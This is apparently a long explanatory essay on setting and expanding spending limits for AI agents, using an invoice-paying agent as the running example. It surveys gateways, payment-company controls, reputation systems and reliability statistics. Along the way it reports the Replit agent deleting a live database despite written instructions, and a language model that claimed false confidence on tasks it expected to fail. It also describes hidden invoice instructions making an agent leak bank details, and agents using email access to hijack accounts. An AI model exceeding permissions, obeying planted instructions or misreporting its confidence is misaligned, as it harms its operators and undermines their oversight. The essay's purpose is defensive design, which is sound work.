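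The simpler alternative is to sort actions into a few tiers. An operator might let the agent read records freely and make reversible changes within a cap, require it to ask before doing anything hard to reverse, and forbid it from deleting the payment history. Tiers are cruder than scores, but staff can understand them and an auditor can check them. An action's tier should depend on its details as well as its name. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, gives the example of an agent that controls how many copies of a program are running. Reducing the number from five to four is routine, but reducing it to zero shuts the service down. For the invoice agent, tiers with dollar caps are probably enough. Scores make more sense when the same action is safe in some situations and dangerous in others.

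### Small permissions that combine into a large one

Both methods can fail if the operator judges each permission separately. Suppose the invoice agent can read invoices from strangers, look up suppliers' bank details and send email. It needs the first two for its work and the third to answer suppliers' questions. But a fraudster could hide an instruction in an invoice telling the agent to email every supplier's bank details to an outside address, which the agent couldn't do with any one of these permissions alone.

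Serious harm usually requires an agent to combine exposure to untrusted content, access to sensitive data or powerful actions, and a way to send information out or change something. Podala Narasimha describes this general pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison popularized and Meta turned into a guideline called the "Agents Rule of Two." Removing any one of the three conditions greatly limits what an attacker can do. The company could let the agent draft emails that a human sends, or let it write only to addresses already on file.

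Permission to read email is particularly powerful. Shi and colleagues point out that an agent could use it to summarize meeting notes or to extract password-reset links. Those links could let the agent take over accounts the operator never gave it access to.

Checking every combination becomes impractical as permissions are added. Ten permissions make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Looking for the three dangerous ingredients is faster, but it won't catch everything. For example, an agent that can add new suppliers and pay them can send money to a thief without being tricked by anyone, if it makes a bad enough mistake. Each new permission, even one that seems trivial, should therefore prompt a review of the agent's whole set.

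### Why the limit has to sit outside the model

An instruction such as "never pay more than $100" can fail because the model receives it as text, along with the invoices, and does not reliably distinguish its operator's orders from orders in a document. Podala Narasimha argues that "the model is not a security boundary." Training and careful instructions make bad behavior less likely, but a limit should hold even if an attacker fully controls the agent.

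Instructions can fail without an attacker too. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. Lemkin had told the agent in writing to change nothing without permission. In response, Replit's chief executive announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones, a limit in code that doesn't depend on the agent following instructions.

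A separate program, often called a gateway, would enforce such a limit on the invoice agent. The agent has no bank password or direct connection to the bank, so it sends the gateway the supplier, amount and invoice number for each proposed payment. The gateway checks that the supplier is on the approved list, that the amount is at most $100, and that the payment would not take the day's total above $2,000. It uses the bank password to pay only if all three checks pass, and it records every request. The agent must not be able to edit the gateway's rules or reset its running total.

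A second limit at the bank would protect the company if the agent got around the gateway. Podala Narasimha recommends the same kind of backup for agents that manage computer systems. In one example, the system that carries out the agent's commands refuses all deletions from agents, even when an agent uses a stolen password to bypass the gateway. The design draws on established security practice, but the paper does not measure how many attacks it would stop.

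Shi and colleagues are more pessimistic about fixed permissions. They prove that no program can determine in advance, for every possible agent, whether the agent will ever break a given set of rules. But a gateway can refuse the twenty-first $100 payment of the day without predicting anything. It can't recognize that a $90 invoice from an approved supplier is a forgery. Code outside the model can enforce the $20,000 limit on exposure, but the agent can still make many mistakes within that limit.

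### What payment companies offer

Several companies now sell or plan controls of this kind. Walmart announced Agent Profiles in October 2026 and said it would launch them within a month. According to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026), customers can approve every purchase or let an agent buy on its own up to a limit such as $50, $100 or $200. They can delete an agent's profile at any time. *Walmart lets AI agents buy within customer-set limits* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Walmart compares the arrangement to adding an authorized user to a credit card, although the agent never sees the card number. Customers should check whether a limit applies to each order or to each month, because an agent with a $100 cap per order can spend far more in a month than one with a $100 monthly cap.

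Mastercard's Agent Pay lets an agent make purchases within a set budget. For example, the agent can watch ticket prices and buy when they fall. Umoh reports in *What if a rogue AI agent goes on a spending spree?* that Mastercard wants to know which agent is buying, who permitted it and what it may buy, and wants a human to be able to refuse the purchase. Umoh also points out that an agent could book a nonrefundable flight for the wrong date without exceeding its budget.

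Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a set of technical rules for purchases by agents, focuses more on evidence. It records the information each party to a purchase received, which can help settle a dispute, according to Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026). The article describes a customer who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The shop accepts the order because the customer authorized the agent weeks earlier, and the instruction not to buy never left the agent company's system. To enforce that instruction, the shop would have to receive it with the order.

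Some banks are stricter and, in effect, set a ceiling of zero for outside agents. *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks* (Cross, 2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab let these agents view accounts but block them from moving customers' money.

None of these companies has described a limit that rises with an agent's track record. At Walmart, the customer sets the limit and decides whether to raise it. A customer could start an agent at $50 and move it to $100 after a few good months, but would have to judge the agent's record without help. Google's records could eventually help with that, since they tie purchases to the permissions behind them, but they would not show whether the agent had bought the right item.

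## Deciding whose track record it is

Before raising an agent's limit from $50 to $100, a Walmart customer needs to know whether it is the same agent that built the track record. Lenders rarely have to ask this about a cardholder, but an AI agent's vendor or operator can replace nearly everything that determines its behavior without changing its name.

### What persists in an agent

An agent's behavior depends on its model version, its instructions, its tools, its memory of past work, and the operator whose tasks it handles. The invoice agent earned its record with one particular combination of these five.

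Companies that replace a model usually give the new one the old instructions and memory and expect the same behavior. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested this expectation in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, using three models from different developers. Each received the same role description, which called rules non-negotiable, and the same three memories of resisting pressure to cut corners. The researchers asked each agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, gave it a decision to make from one of 12 regulated fields, and then challenged its answer. They also reran each model in a fresh session to see how much its behavior varied when nothing had changed.

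Across 5,760 runs, some but not all replacements changed the agent's compliance by more than this ordinary variation. Asking the models did not reveal the difference, because all of them answered that they would follow the rules. The shared instructions and memories made one model much more compliant but had almost no effect on the other two. Swapping rival models is a bigger change than a vendor's routine update, but Kang and colleagues also cite earlier research in which successive versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 behaved quite differently, so an unchanged model name doesn't show that an update is safe.

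Memory can preserve behavior that the operator thinks it has removed. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) replaced an agent's cautious instructions with ones that favored quick decisions, and let the agent store memories of users who rewarded speed. Tallam then restored the cautious instructions but kept the memories. Another model scored how strongly the agent's answers showed the quick, decisive style. The score was 2.0 with the original instructions, 7.0 with the new ones and 5.4 after the restoration, so about two-thirds of the change remained. The test had only five tasks and one family of models, so the exact share means little. Still, a company that undoes a bad change to its agent's instructions should also restore the memory from before the change.

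An agent's track record also depends on its tools and operator. If the company switches accounting software, the same model may misread a field it used to read correctly. If another company takes over the agent, the suppliers and invoices will be different, and so will the effort staff put into finding errors.

### Full reset or partial carry-over

The strictest rule is to start again after every change of model. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) proposes this for networks of agents, with any such change canceling the earlier evidence and triggering new checks. Nobody could then argue that an update was too small to count, and a vendor could not quietly move a trusted agent to a cheaper model. Kang and colleagues' results support this rule, because a company can't tell which replacements will change behavior until it tests them.

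A full reset after every model update can keep an agent from ever qualifying for a higher limit, though. Suppose the company wants 1,000 checked payments before it raises the invoice agent's limit. At 300 payments a month, and with ten working days for errors to surface, that takes nearly four months. If the vendor updates the model every three months, the agent never gets there. The company would also have a reason to put off updates, including those that fix security flaws.

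Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, agrees that an agent should not keep its permissions after a change merely because its identity stayed the same, but would recheck only the evidence that the change affects. The operator keeps a map of which evidence supports which permission. If the invoice agent gets a new email tool, the company retests its emails and leaves its payment limit alone. In tests on simulated trades, Shajari's software cut permissions when the evidence for them no longer applied, and blocked orders approved under the old permissions. Drawing the map is the harder part, since a new email tool affects a few tasks but a new model could affect all of them.

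An old record can still be useful after a model change. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) includes the past performance of similar systems in the evidence an assessor should examine before testing new software. One crude method is to count each old payment as a fraction of a new one. Suppose the old version made three errors in 3,000 payments and the new version has made three in 300. Counting the old payments in full gives an error rate of 0.18%, ignoring them gives 1%, and counting each as a fifth of a payment gives 0.4%.

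The fraction is a guess, and the right one probably differs between pairs of models. Here the new results also conflict with the old ones. If the error rate were still 0.1%, fewer than one in 250 sets of 300 payments would contain three or more errors, so the company should stop using the old record altogether.

The company can quickly get better evidence by giving the new version a thousand past invoices that staff have already checked, with payments switched off, and comparing its decisions with the correct ones. This replay can't show how the agent would handle a new kind of fraud, but it tests what the agent does instead of relying on promises about it. After a model change, the best compromise is probably to return the agent to its starting limit, replay old invoices, and then give the old record partial weight, while other changes call for fewer precautions.

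| What changed | How much of the invoice agent's record should survive |
|---|---|
| Nothing, but the company starts another copy | All of it, with no additional limit |
| Model | None until the new version passes a replay, then a discounted share |
| Instructions | Most of it after a replay, but none for tasks whose rules changed |
| Tools | All of it for tasks that don't use the new tool, none for tasks that do |
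| Memory, through ordinary use | All of it, with occasional replays to catch gradual changes |
| Memory, through erasure or editing | Most of it after a replay with the new memory |
| Operator | None, though a good record is a reason to try the agent |

### A separate record for each skill

Several rows of this table work only if the company keeps a separate record for each task. Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *The Agentic Company OS*, propose attaching trust to each of an agent's skills instead of to the agent as a whole. In their example, a sales agent screens potential customers on its own but may only write drafts when negotiating a contract. They have not tested the design, but a simple calculation shows why it makes sense.

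Suppose the invoice agent has made 2,900 routine payments and, under supervision, 100 changes to suppliers' bank details. Staff found three wrong payments and five wrong changes. The agent's overall error rate is only 0.27% (8 in 3,000), but the rate is 0.1% for payments and 5% for bank details, and a wrong bank detail can misdirect a $50,000 invoice. With one combined record, the agent's error rate would fall every time it correctly paid another easy bill. With separate records, its payment history might justify a higher payment limit, but it would still need supervision to change bank details.

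A bank can use one credit score for different kinds of loans, since somebody who repays a card is also more likely to repay a car loan. An AI agent's record carries over less well from one task to another, since paying the amount printed on an invoice takes little of the judgment needed to decide whether a request to change a bank account is genuine.

The company could also divide the records too finely. If it kept one for every supplier, currency and invoice size, most would contain too few payments to be useful. Two tasks can share a record if they need the same information and could go wrong in the same way. Bills of $100 from two stationery suppliers can share one, but a $50,000 construction invoice with staged payments needs a separate record.

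Some failures should count against more than one skill. An agent that obeys an instruction hidden in an invoice would probably obey one hidden in an email, so the company should cut the agent's permissions for every task that involves reading text from outsiders, even tasks where its record is clean.

### When copies fail together

A new copy of an unchanged agent can share the original's record, because it would behave the same way in the same circumstances. But giving each copy the original's limit as well increases the total expected loss. An agent with a $1,000 limit and a 1% chance per year of failing and losing the full amount has an expected loss of $10 a year. For 1,000 such copies, the expected loss is 1,000 × 0.01 × $1,000 = $10,000 a year.

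That average is the same whether the copies fail independently or together, but the worst case is very different. If they fail independently, about ten fail in a typical year, and the chance that more than 21 fail is below one in 1,000. If a shared flaw means they can only fail together, the company has a 99% chance of losing nothing and a 1% chance of losing $1 million.

Lenders have a milder version of this problem because a recession makes many borrowers default at once. To estimate the losses in a very bad year, the Basel Committee adapted a formula from the mathematician Oldrich Vasicek. It gives each borrower a financial health score, *X*:

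*X* = √ρ × *Z* + √(1 − ρ) × ε

*Z* is the state of the economy, which is the same for everyone, and ε is the borrower's own luck. Both follow a standard bell curve. The correlation, ρ, runs from 0 to 1 and sets how much the shared factor matters. A borrower defaults when *X* falls below a threshold that matches the average probability of default, PD. In a large group of borrowers, the share who default for a given *Z* is then

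share = Φ[ (Φ⁻¹(PD) − √ρ × *Z*) / √(1 − ρ) ]

Φ gives the chance that a draw from the bell curve falls below a given number, and Φ⁻¹ does the reverse. The Basel rules set *Z* to −3.09, a year so bad that only one in 1,000 is worse. They assume a correlation of 4% for credit cards, 15% for home mortgages and 12 to 24% for most corporate loans. Card defaults depend relatively little on the economy and more on individual events such as illness or divorce.

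Applied to the 1,000 copies, the formula gives these losses for a one-in-1,000 year:

| Correlation | Copies that fail | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | $10,000 |
| 4%, as for credit cards | 41 | $41,000 |
| 15%, as for mortgages | 110 | $110,000 |
| 50% | 421 | $421,000 |
| 90% | 972 | $972,000 |

(The first row shows 10 failures instead of 21 because the formula assumes a group so large that individual luck averages out.)

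The company has no good estimate of the correlation for its own agents, but it is probably far above 4%. The copies share a model and instructions, so a forged invoice that fools one is likely to fool the others, and a faulty update can reach them all on the same day. The correlation is below 100% because the copies handle different invoices and the model doesn't always respond the same way. Using several models might lower it further, if those models make different mistakes.

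Without a reliable figure, the company should plan for all the copies failing at once and put a single cap on their combined payments. Ten invoice agents with separate daily caps of $2,000 have an exposure of $200,000. Their busy days won't all coincide, so if invoices arrive at random, a shared daily cap of about $16,000 would delay work about as rarely as the separate caps and would reduce the exposure to $160,000. With a shared cap, starting an eleventh copy would not add to the possible loss.

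### Cheap new identities

The company knows which invoice agent it runs and who sold it, but in an open market, the owner of an agent with a bad record can bring it back under a new name. Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied this problem among people on the early internet in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. In their model, strangers meet in random pairs and each either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each gains 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Everyone can see the history attached to a name, but anyone can take a new name for free.

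If everybody trusted newcomers, a player could cheat in every round and change names each time. Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by letting established players take advantage of them at first, because a cheater who changes names then has to go through this again. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does much better in a large population where people sometimes make mistakes. Honest newcomers lose out too. If a tenth of the players are replaced each round, dues reduce the total payoff by about 5% compared with full cooperation.

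A low starting limit for new agents is also a form of dues, and a fairly wasteful one. Friedman and Resnick point out that limiting newcomers to small stakes is less efficient than having them transfer something to established players, because the forgone business benefits nobody. An entry fee avoids that waste, but it has to exceed what an owner can gain by misusing and abandoning an old identity. A fee high enough to deter a rich cheat may exclude honest participants who are poor.

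Their preferred solution is for an intermediary to give each person one permanent pseudonym per market. The intermediary checks who the person is, but encryption keeps it from learning which pseudonym that person uses. For agents, the permanent identity would have to belong to the person or company responsible for the agent, since anyone can copy an agent.

Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a standard for registering agents on a blockchain (a shared public ledger), is much more permissive. Anyone can register an agent, and the identity is a token that its owner can transfer, so a buyer could acquire a good reputation without earning it. The identity also doesn't include the underlying model. In the *ERC-8004* discussion forum, an AI developer called this a big gap. Another participant replied that services that depend on a particular model could arrange to verify it, and that the rest could rely on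 reputation.

So far, that reputation is close to worthless. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 173,473 registrations and about 155,000 ratings on three blockchains up to May 2026. Only 3 to 15% of the registered agents, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file that listed a service. At least 98.7% of ratings came with no evidence that the reviewer had paid the agent or given it a task. The rules bar owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around this by opening another account. One perfect rating, which cost between $0.0027 and $0.055, was enough to lift the typical agent's score above 90 out of 100.

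Posing as many separate people in this way is called a Sybil attack. Xiong and colleagues looked for such attacks by tracing which accounts got their first money from the same source, and flagged 59 to 91% of reviewers. Shared funding doesn't prove fraud, but without the flagged reviews, most rated agents on two of the three blockchains would have no rating. *AgentValve* (2026) adds that a reputation score doesn't limit the amount at stake. A buyer's agent that treats a high score as permission to pay could lose any amount.

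Payments are harder to fake than ratings. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a study from the payments company Circle, used 66.1 million payments made through x402, a system that lets software pay for web services automatically. The payments were made over 157 days in 2026 and totaled $6.1 million, with a median of one cent. Anduin rates an unfamiliar provider for a buyer by checking whether other customers of the buyer's existing providers have paid it. A fraudster can invent customers, but they count only if they spend real money at those existing providers, and the unfamiliar provider's rating can never exceed the amount they spend there.

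The researchers tested the ratings on 813 buyers who later tried a new provider. For about 23% of these buyers, the best version of Anduin gave the top rank to the provider they chose, out of an average of 381 candidates. A simpler method, which counts how many similar buyers have paid each provider, did equally well, but reaching the top of all 813 buyers' rankings would cost a fraudster only $358 under that method, compared with $8,259 under Anduin. The higher figure is 20% of what those buyers had spent in 90 days.

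The true cost could be lower. Ramji and colleagues treat the money that fake customers spend as lost, but a fraudster might use or resell the services that money buys. They also assume that the fraudster controls none of the providers the buyer already pays, which is false if the fraudster first runs an honest service to win customers. The test measured which provider buyers chose, not whether that provider was any good.

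Even taken at face value, the protection suits only small payments. The largest buyer in the sample had spent $12,612, and a fraudster could reach the top of that buyer's ranking for $291. A buyer could cap its payments to any unfamiliar provider below the cost of faking the rating. That would work for services that cost a few cents, but a fraudster would readily pay $291 for a chance to collect a single $50,000 invoice.

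## Judging how much a clean record proves

Once a company knows that a track record belongs to the agent it is running, it has to decide how much the record proves. An invoice agent that has made 300 payments without a known error might be nearly perfect, or it might get one payment in 200 wrong. An agent with that error rate would still have a 22% chance of making 300 payments without an error. The simplest way to weigh these possibilities assumes that the agent's error rate is fixed and that the agent isn't behaving well in order to gain wider access.

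### The rule of three

If an agent gets a share *p* of its payments wrong, and each payment is independent of the others, the chance of *n* correct payments in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians look for the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three, and it gives a 95% upper bound on the error rate. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule when they read reports of operations with no complications.

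After 300 clean payments, the upper bound on the agent's error rate is 1%. The true rate may be far lower, but if it were 1% or more, the agent would have had at most about a 5% chance of making all 300 payments without an error.

| Clean payments | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Time at 300 payments a month |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Less than a day |
| 50 | 5.8% | 4 working days |
| 300 | 1% | 1 month |
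| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 months |
| 300,000 | 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 83 years |

A short clean record proves very little. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), a paper on controlling what agents do, makes this point about promoting an agent after an arbitrary threshold of ten clean approvals.

An error raises the number of trials needed, but the earlier trials still count. According to *CORE-RL* (2026), showing a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one or 105 with two. For the invoice agent, one error raises the number of payments needed to show an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence from about 300 to 473.

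The acceptable error rate depends on what an error costs. A 0.1% rate costs little on $100 payments, but on $50,000 invoices it would cost an average of $50 per invoice. Even a low rate per action can make failure nearly certain over many actions. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* gives an example in which 1,000 unattended actions, each with a 0.5% failure rate, have a 99.3% chance of including at least one failure.

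### Starting from a prior belief

The rule of three ignores everything except the record. A Bayesian calculation starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible error rate before any payments, and updates it as results come in. The updated version is called the posterior. For error rates, statisticians often use a beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*), which works roughly like having already seen *a* errors in *a* + *b* payments. After *r* errors in *n* further payments, the posterior is Beta(*a* + *r*, *b* + *n* − *r*). The chance that the next payment is wrong is then

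(*a* + *r*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*)

The choice of prior matters a lot when the record is short:

| Prior | Expected error rate after 300 clean payments | 95% upper bound after 300 | 95% upper bound after 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All error rates equally likely, Beta(1, 1) | 0.33% | 0.99% | 0.10% |
| Similar agents did well, Beta(1, 999) | 0.08% | 0.23% | 0.07% |
| Similar agents did badly, Beta(2, 98) | 0.50% | 1.18% | 0.15% |

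After 300 payments, the most pessimistic upper bound is five times the most optimistic one. After 3,000, it is only twice as high.

The first prior, which may look neutral, gives a 50% chance that the agent gets more than half its payments wrong, and nobody would believe that of an agent they were about to deploy. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows that with other supposedly neutral priors, the upper bound after ten clean trials can be anywhere from almost zero to 24%. It recommends basing the prior on what is already known. In one example, 167 patients receive a new contrast agent for X-rays and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%. A prior centered on the old contrast agent's known risk of 0.15% gives 0.11%.

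Winkler and colleagues also warn against using an upper bound as a best estimate. One author's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening program that had produced about 13,000 correct negatives and no earlier positives. The chance that she had the disorder was 1.8% using the rule-of-three upper bound for the test's false-positive rate and 5.3% using their best estimate of that rate, so the seemingly cautious bound made the danger look smaller.

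An operator can make the same mistake. Suppose a clerk gets 0.2% of invoices wrong and the company starts with the optimistic prior. After 300 clean payments, the agent looks slightly worse than the clerk if the company uses the upper bound of 0.23%, but much better if it uses the expected error rate of 0.08%. The expected rate is right for comparing average costs. The upper bound helps the company check whether it could absorb the losses if the agent is worse than expected.

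### The limits of proof by operation

Engineers met this problem long before AI agents, in software for aircraft and nuclear plants. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, calculated what an observer with no prior beliefs should conclude when software has run for a time *t*₀ without failing. The chance that it will run for a further time *t* is

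*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

Software that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of running that long again without failing. Likewise, an agent with 300 clean payments has about an even chance of making 300 more clean ones, if the company knew nothing about it beforehand.

Strong prior beliefs can give a better answer, but that answer then depends mostly on the beliefs. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, engineers want an even chance that a system will run for a million hours, but can test it for only a thousand. A clean test is enough only if they already thought the chance was about 46%.

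Fixing errors as they appear helps less and less, because the frequent ones show up first. Littlewood and Strigini found in data from a command and control system that almost 12 times as much testing lengthened the average time between failures less than fourfold.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculate how long it would take to test aircraft control software that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers would have to run one copy for about 1.14 million years to expect a single failure, or 10,000 copies for 114 years.

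They allow an exception for systems that make decisions rarely and that testers can run much faster than in normal use. The invoice agent qualifies, since it pays a bill about every half hour of the working day but may need only ten seconds to decide. A hundred copies could process 300,000 test invoices in about eight hours. However, the company receives only 3,600 small invoices a year, and somebody has to know the right decision for each test invoice. Butler and Finelli note that checking a program's answer often takes longer than producing it.

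### Building confidence while use grows

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) later took a more hopeful approach in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*. They accept that nobody can prove a self-driving car safe for its whole life before it goes on the road. They ask instead how much further it can drive with, for example, a 95% chance of no accident. That distance grows as the car drives more without an accident.

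The calculation starts with the prior probability that the system has no fault that could cause the accident in question. If the system does have one, the calculation assumes the failure rate that gives the most pessimistic prediction, given the clean record. A very high rate would probably have caused an accident already, and a very low one would do little harm, so the worst rate lies in between.

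Applied to payments, their figures for 95% confidence are:

| Prior probability that the agent cannot fail in this way | Further payments justified by 300 clean ones |
|---|---|
| 50% | 60 |
| 82% | 300 |
| 92% | 1,500 |

A clean record justifies a certain number of further payments, so a busier agent uses them up sooner. With a prior of 82%, five clean months (1,500 payments) justify 1,500 more. Those would last another five months at the present pace, but less than two months if the company tripled the agent's workload.

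Gradual growth reduces this effect. Bishop and colleagues simulated a fleet of five industrial vehicles that ran for two years without an accident. The period covered by 95% confidence fell to 10 months when ten new vehicles then joined every month, but it never fell below about 15 months when only three joined each month for the first year.

The method depends heavily on the prior, and its inventors say it does not "create evidence out of thin air." A zero failure rate is hard to believe of any complex system that uses machine learning. The inventors suggest assuming a tiny rate instead, but this works only over short periods unless other evidence improves the estimate. Prior assessments can also be badly wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples.

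A single accident destroys all the confidence, so the method doesn't suit an invoice agent's ordinary mistakes. It could work for a rare disaster that the company has designed its system to prevent, such as a payment to a supplier who isn't on the approved list. The gateway that checks the list is simple enough that it could plausibly have no relevant fault. Future tasks must also resemble past ones, so a record of small payments can justify more small payments but not larger ones.

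### Errors that nobody finds

All these calculations assume that somebody would have noticed an error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends two questions about any study that reports no harm: how thoroughly did the researchers look, and how many patients did they follow for how long? The company can build the first question into the rule of three:

upper bound ≈ 3 / (number of payments × share of errors that checks would catch)

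If checks catch 60% of errors, 300 apparently clean payments give an upper bound of 1.7% on the agent's error rate, instead of 1%. The company can estimate the share caught by planting known errors among the invoices and counting how many its staff find. The estimate will be too high if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones.

Recent payments shouldn't count until any errors in them have had time to surface. At the end of the agent's first month, only about 157 of its 300 payments are more than ten working days old. If all of those are correct, the upper bound on the error rate is 1.9%. For errors that take 30 working days to surface, the month provides no evidence. *Evaluating Reputation Systems for Agent Mediated e-Commerce* (Gaur, Sharma and Bedi, 2013) calls this delay reputation lag and points out that a dishonest seller can keep cheating until it ends.

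Human review can also hide an agent's errors. Suppose staff review every payment before it goes out. They reject six of the agent's 300 proposals, and the other 294 turn out to be correct. The payment record is perfect, but the agent got 2% of its proposals wrong and would have made all six bad payments without review. The clean record mostly reflects the reviewers' skill, as *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* explains. The company should therefore count rejected proposals as errors.

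Reviewers who approve hundreds of correct invoices may stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose promoting an agent on a skill when people correct its work less often. They acknowledge that a low correction rate can also mean the reviewer has stopped checking, and recommend occasionally planting test cases.

Reviewers get more fatigued as the number of agents grows. At two minutes per invoice, reviewing one agent's payments takes ten hours a month, and reviewing ten agents' payments takes 100. Tomašev and colleagues say that organizations need to find out how many agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or error. A smaller but more careful review may give better evidence. If staff skim all 300 of an agent's invoices and catch 10% of errors, a clean month puts an upper bound of about 10% on the agent's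 error rate. If they thoroughly check a random 60 and find no errors, the bound is about 5%. The sample has to be random, or it may overrepresent the agent's easiest work.

### Records full of easy tasks

An agent's record can also consist mostly of easy tasks because the agent passes hard ones to people. Suppose 30 of the 300 invoices a company receives each month are unclear. The invoice agent correctly refers those to staff and pays the other 270 without error. Its record doesn't show how well it would handle unclear invoices. If the company later tells the agent to handle them itself and it gets 10% wrong, it will make three bad payments a month.

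*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies a version of this problem in which the agent earns a fee for each task it receives. The user sees whether the agent succeeds only after handing over the task, so the agent can hide a likely failure by admitting doubt and letting the user do the work. A language model put in the agent's position mostly made the opposite error, claiming high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. An agent's own confidence is therefore a poor guide to which tasks belong in its record.

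Random selection avoids the problem. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly varies how confident the AI must be before it answers without a human. Experts then judge each possible confidence cutoff by the answers it would have released. As a simpler test, the invoice company could replay a random sample of the invoices that the agent referred to staff and compare the agent's decisions with the staff's.

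A clean record proves less when its tasks are repetitive. If the 300 payments went to 30 suppliers whose invoices never change, the agent may have shown only that it can read 30 invoices. Counting 30 trials instead of 300 raises the upper bound on its error rate from 1% to 9.5%. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics research, gives a similar warning about robot trials that share equipment or an operator.

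### Small payments and large ones

Online marketplaces have long had trouble with reputations built on small sales. Gaur and colleagues describe eBay's rating as the number of positive reviews minus the number of negative ones, so a $5 sale counts as much as a $5,000 sale. They call this the value imbalance problem, and it lets a seller earn a good rating on cheap goods and then cheat on an expensive one. An agent's record on small invoices has the same weakness even if the agent is honest, because it may be worse at handling large ones.

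One remedy is to give larger transactions more weight. Gaur and colleagues propose

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ*x*))

where *x* is the value of the sale and λ sets how quickly the weight rises. With their λ of 0.001, a sale worth 100 has a weight of 0.52 and one worth 2,500 has a weight of 0.92. The weight can't exceed 1, so a $50,000 invoice would count for less than two $100 payments. In their case study, a seller made five honest sales worth 700 each and cheated on one worth 2,000. The weighting made the seller's reputation fall further, but only after the buyer had lost the money.

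Weighting payments by their full dollar value wouldn't solve the problem either. The agent's 3,000 payments of $100 would count as much as six invoices of $50,000, even though it had never handled a large invoice.

The company can instead keep a separate record for each size of invoice, as it does for each skill. Suppose it has also let the agent handle some larger invoices under supervision, and it has made no errors:

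| Invoice size | Clean payments | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Average loss per payment at that rate, for the largest invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $100 | 3,000 | 0.1% | $0.10 |
| $100 to $1,000 | 300 | 1% | $10 |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | 30 | 9.5% | $950 |
| $10,000 to $50,000 | 3 | 63% | $32,000 |

The agent has a perfect record in every row, but the company knows almost nothing about how it handles the largest invoices, which is why separate records are the better method. The dollar value belongs in the last column, where it measures the cost of an error, and shouldn't affect the estimate of how often errors happen.

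But large invoices are rare. At three a month, the agent would need more than eight years to reach 300. A clean record on smaller payments can add a little evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving vehicle with 200 clean runs in a new setting. Adding 1,000 clean runs from its old setting raises confidence in the vehicle from 84% to 90%. That new setting had fewer dangerous situations than the old one. Large invoices are probably harder than small ones, so even less of the agent's record on small ones should carry over.

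### Testing before there is a record

A bank gives a new customer an application score because it has no repayment history to go on. Test results can similarly provide an initial estimate of a new agent's reliability, which is then updated as the agent builds a track record.

General benchmarks are a weak starting point for judging a particular agent. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), agents completed 74.6% of test cases without exceeding their permissions. That figure averages 24 combinations of models, settings and software, and counts an unfinished task as a failure. It is a poor guide to how one invoice agent will behave, just as the national default rate is a poor basis for setting one customer's credit limit.

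A vendor's report of zero failures also needs a close look. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined such reports and found that some AI developers counted repeated attempts at a single task, while others counted tasks, each with up to 30 attempts. A hundred attempts to fool an agent with the same forged invoice are not a hundred independent tests. If a report leaves out the number of trials, the developer may also have rounded a small failure rate down to 0%.

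The company's own tests are more useful, provided it tests the agent on invoices it didn't use for tuning. *READY or Not* (2026) describes a test that used one set of cases to choose how confident an AI system had to be to act alone. The testers then fixed that cutoff and measured the system's success on 375 other cases. If an invoice agent made 375 decisions in such a test without an error, the upper bound on its error rate would be 0.8% before it had made any real payments.

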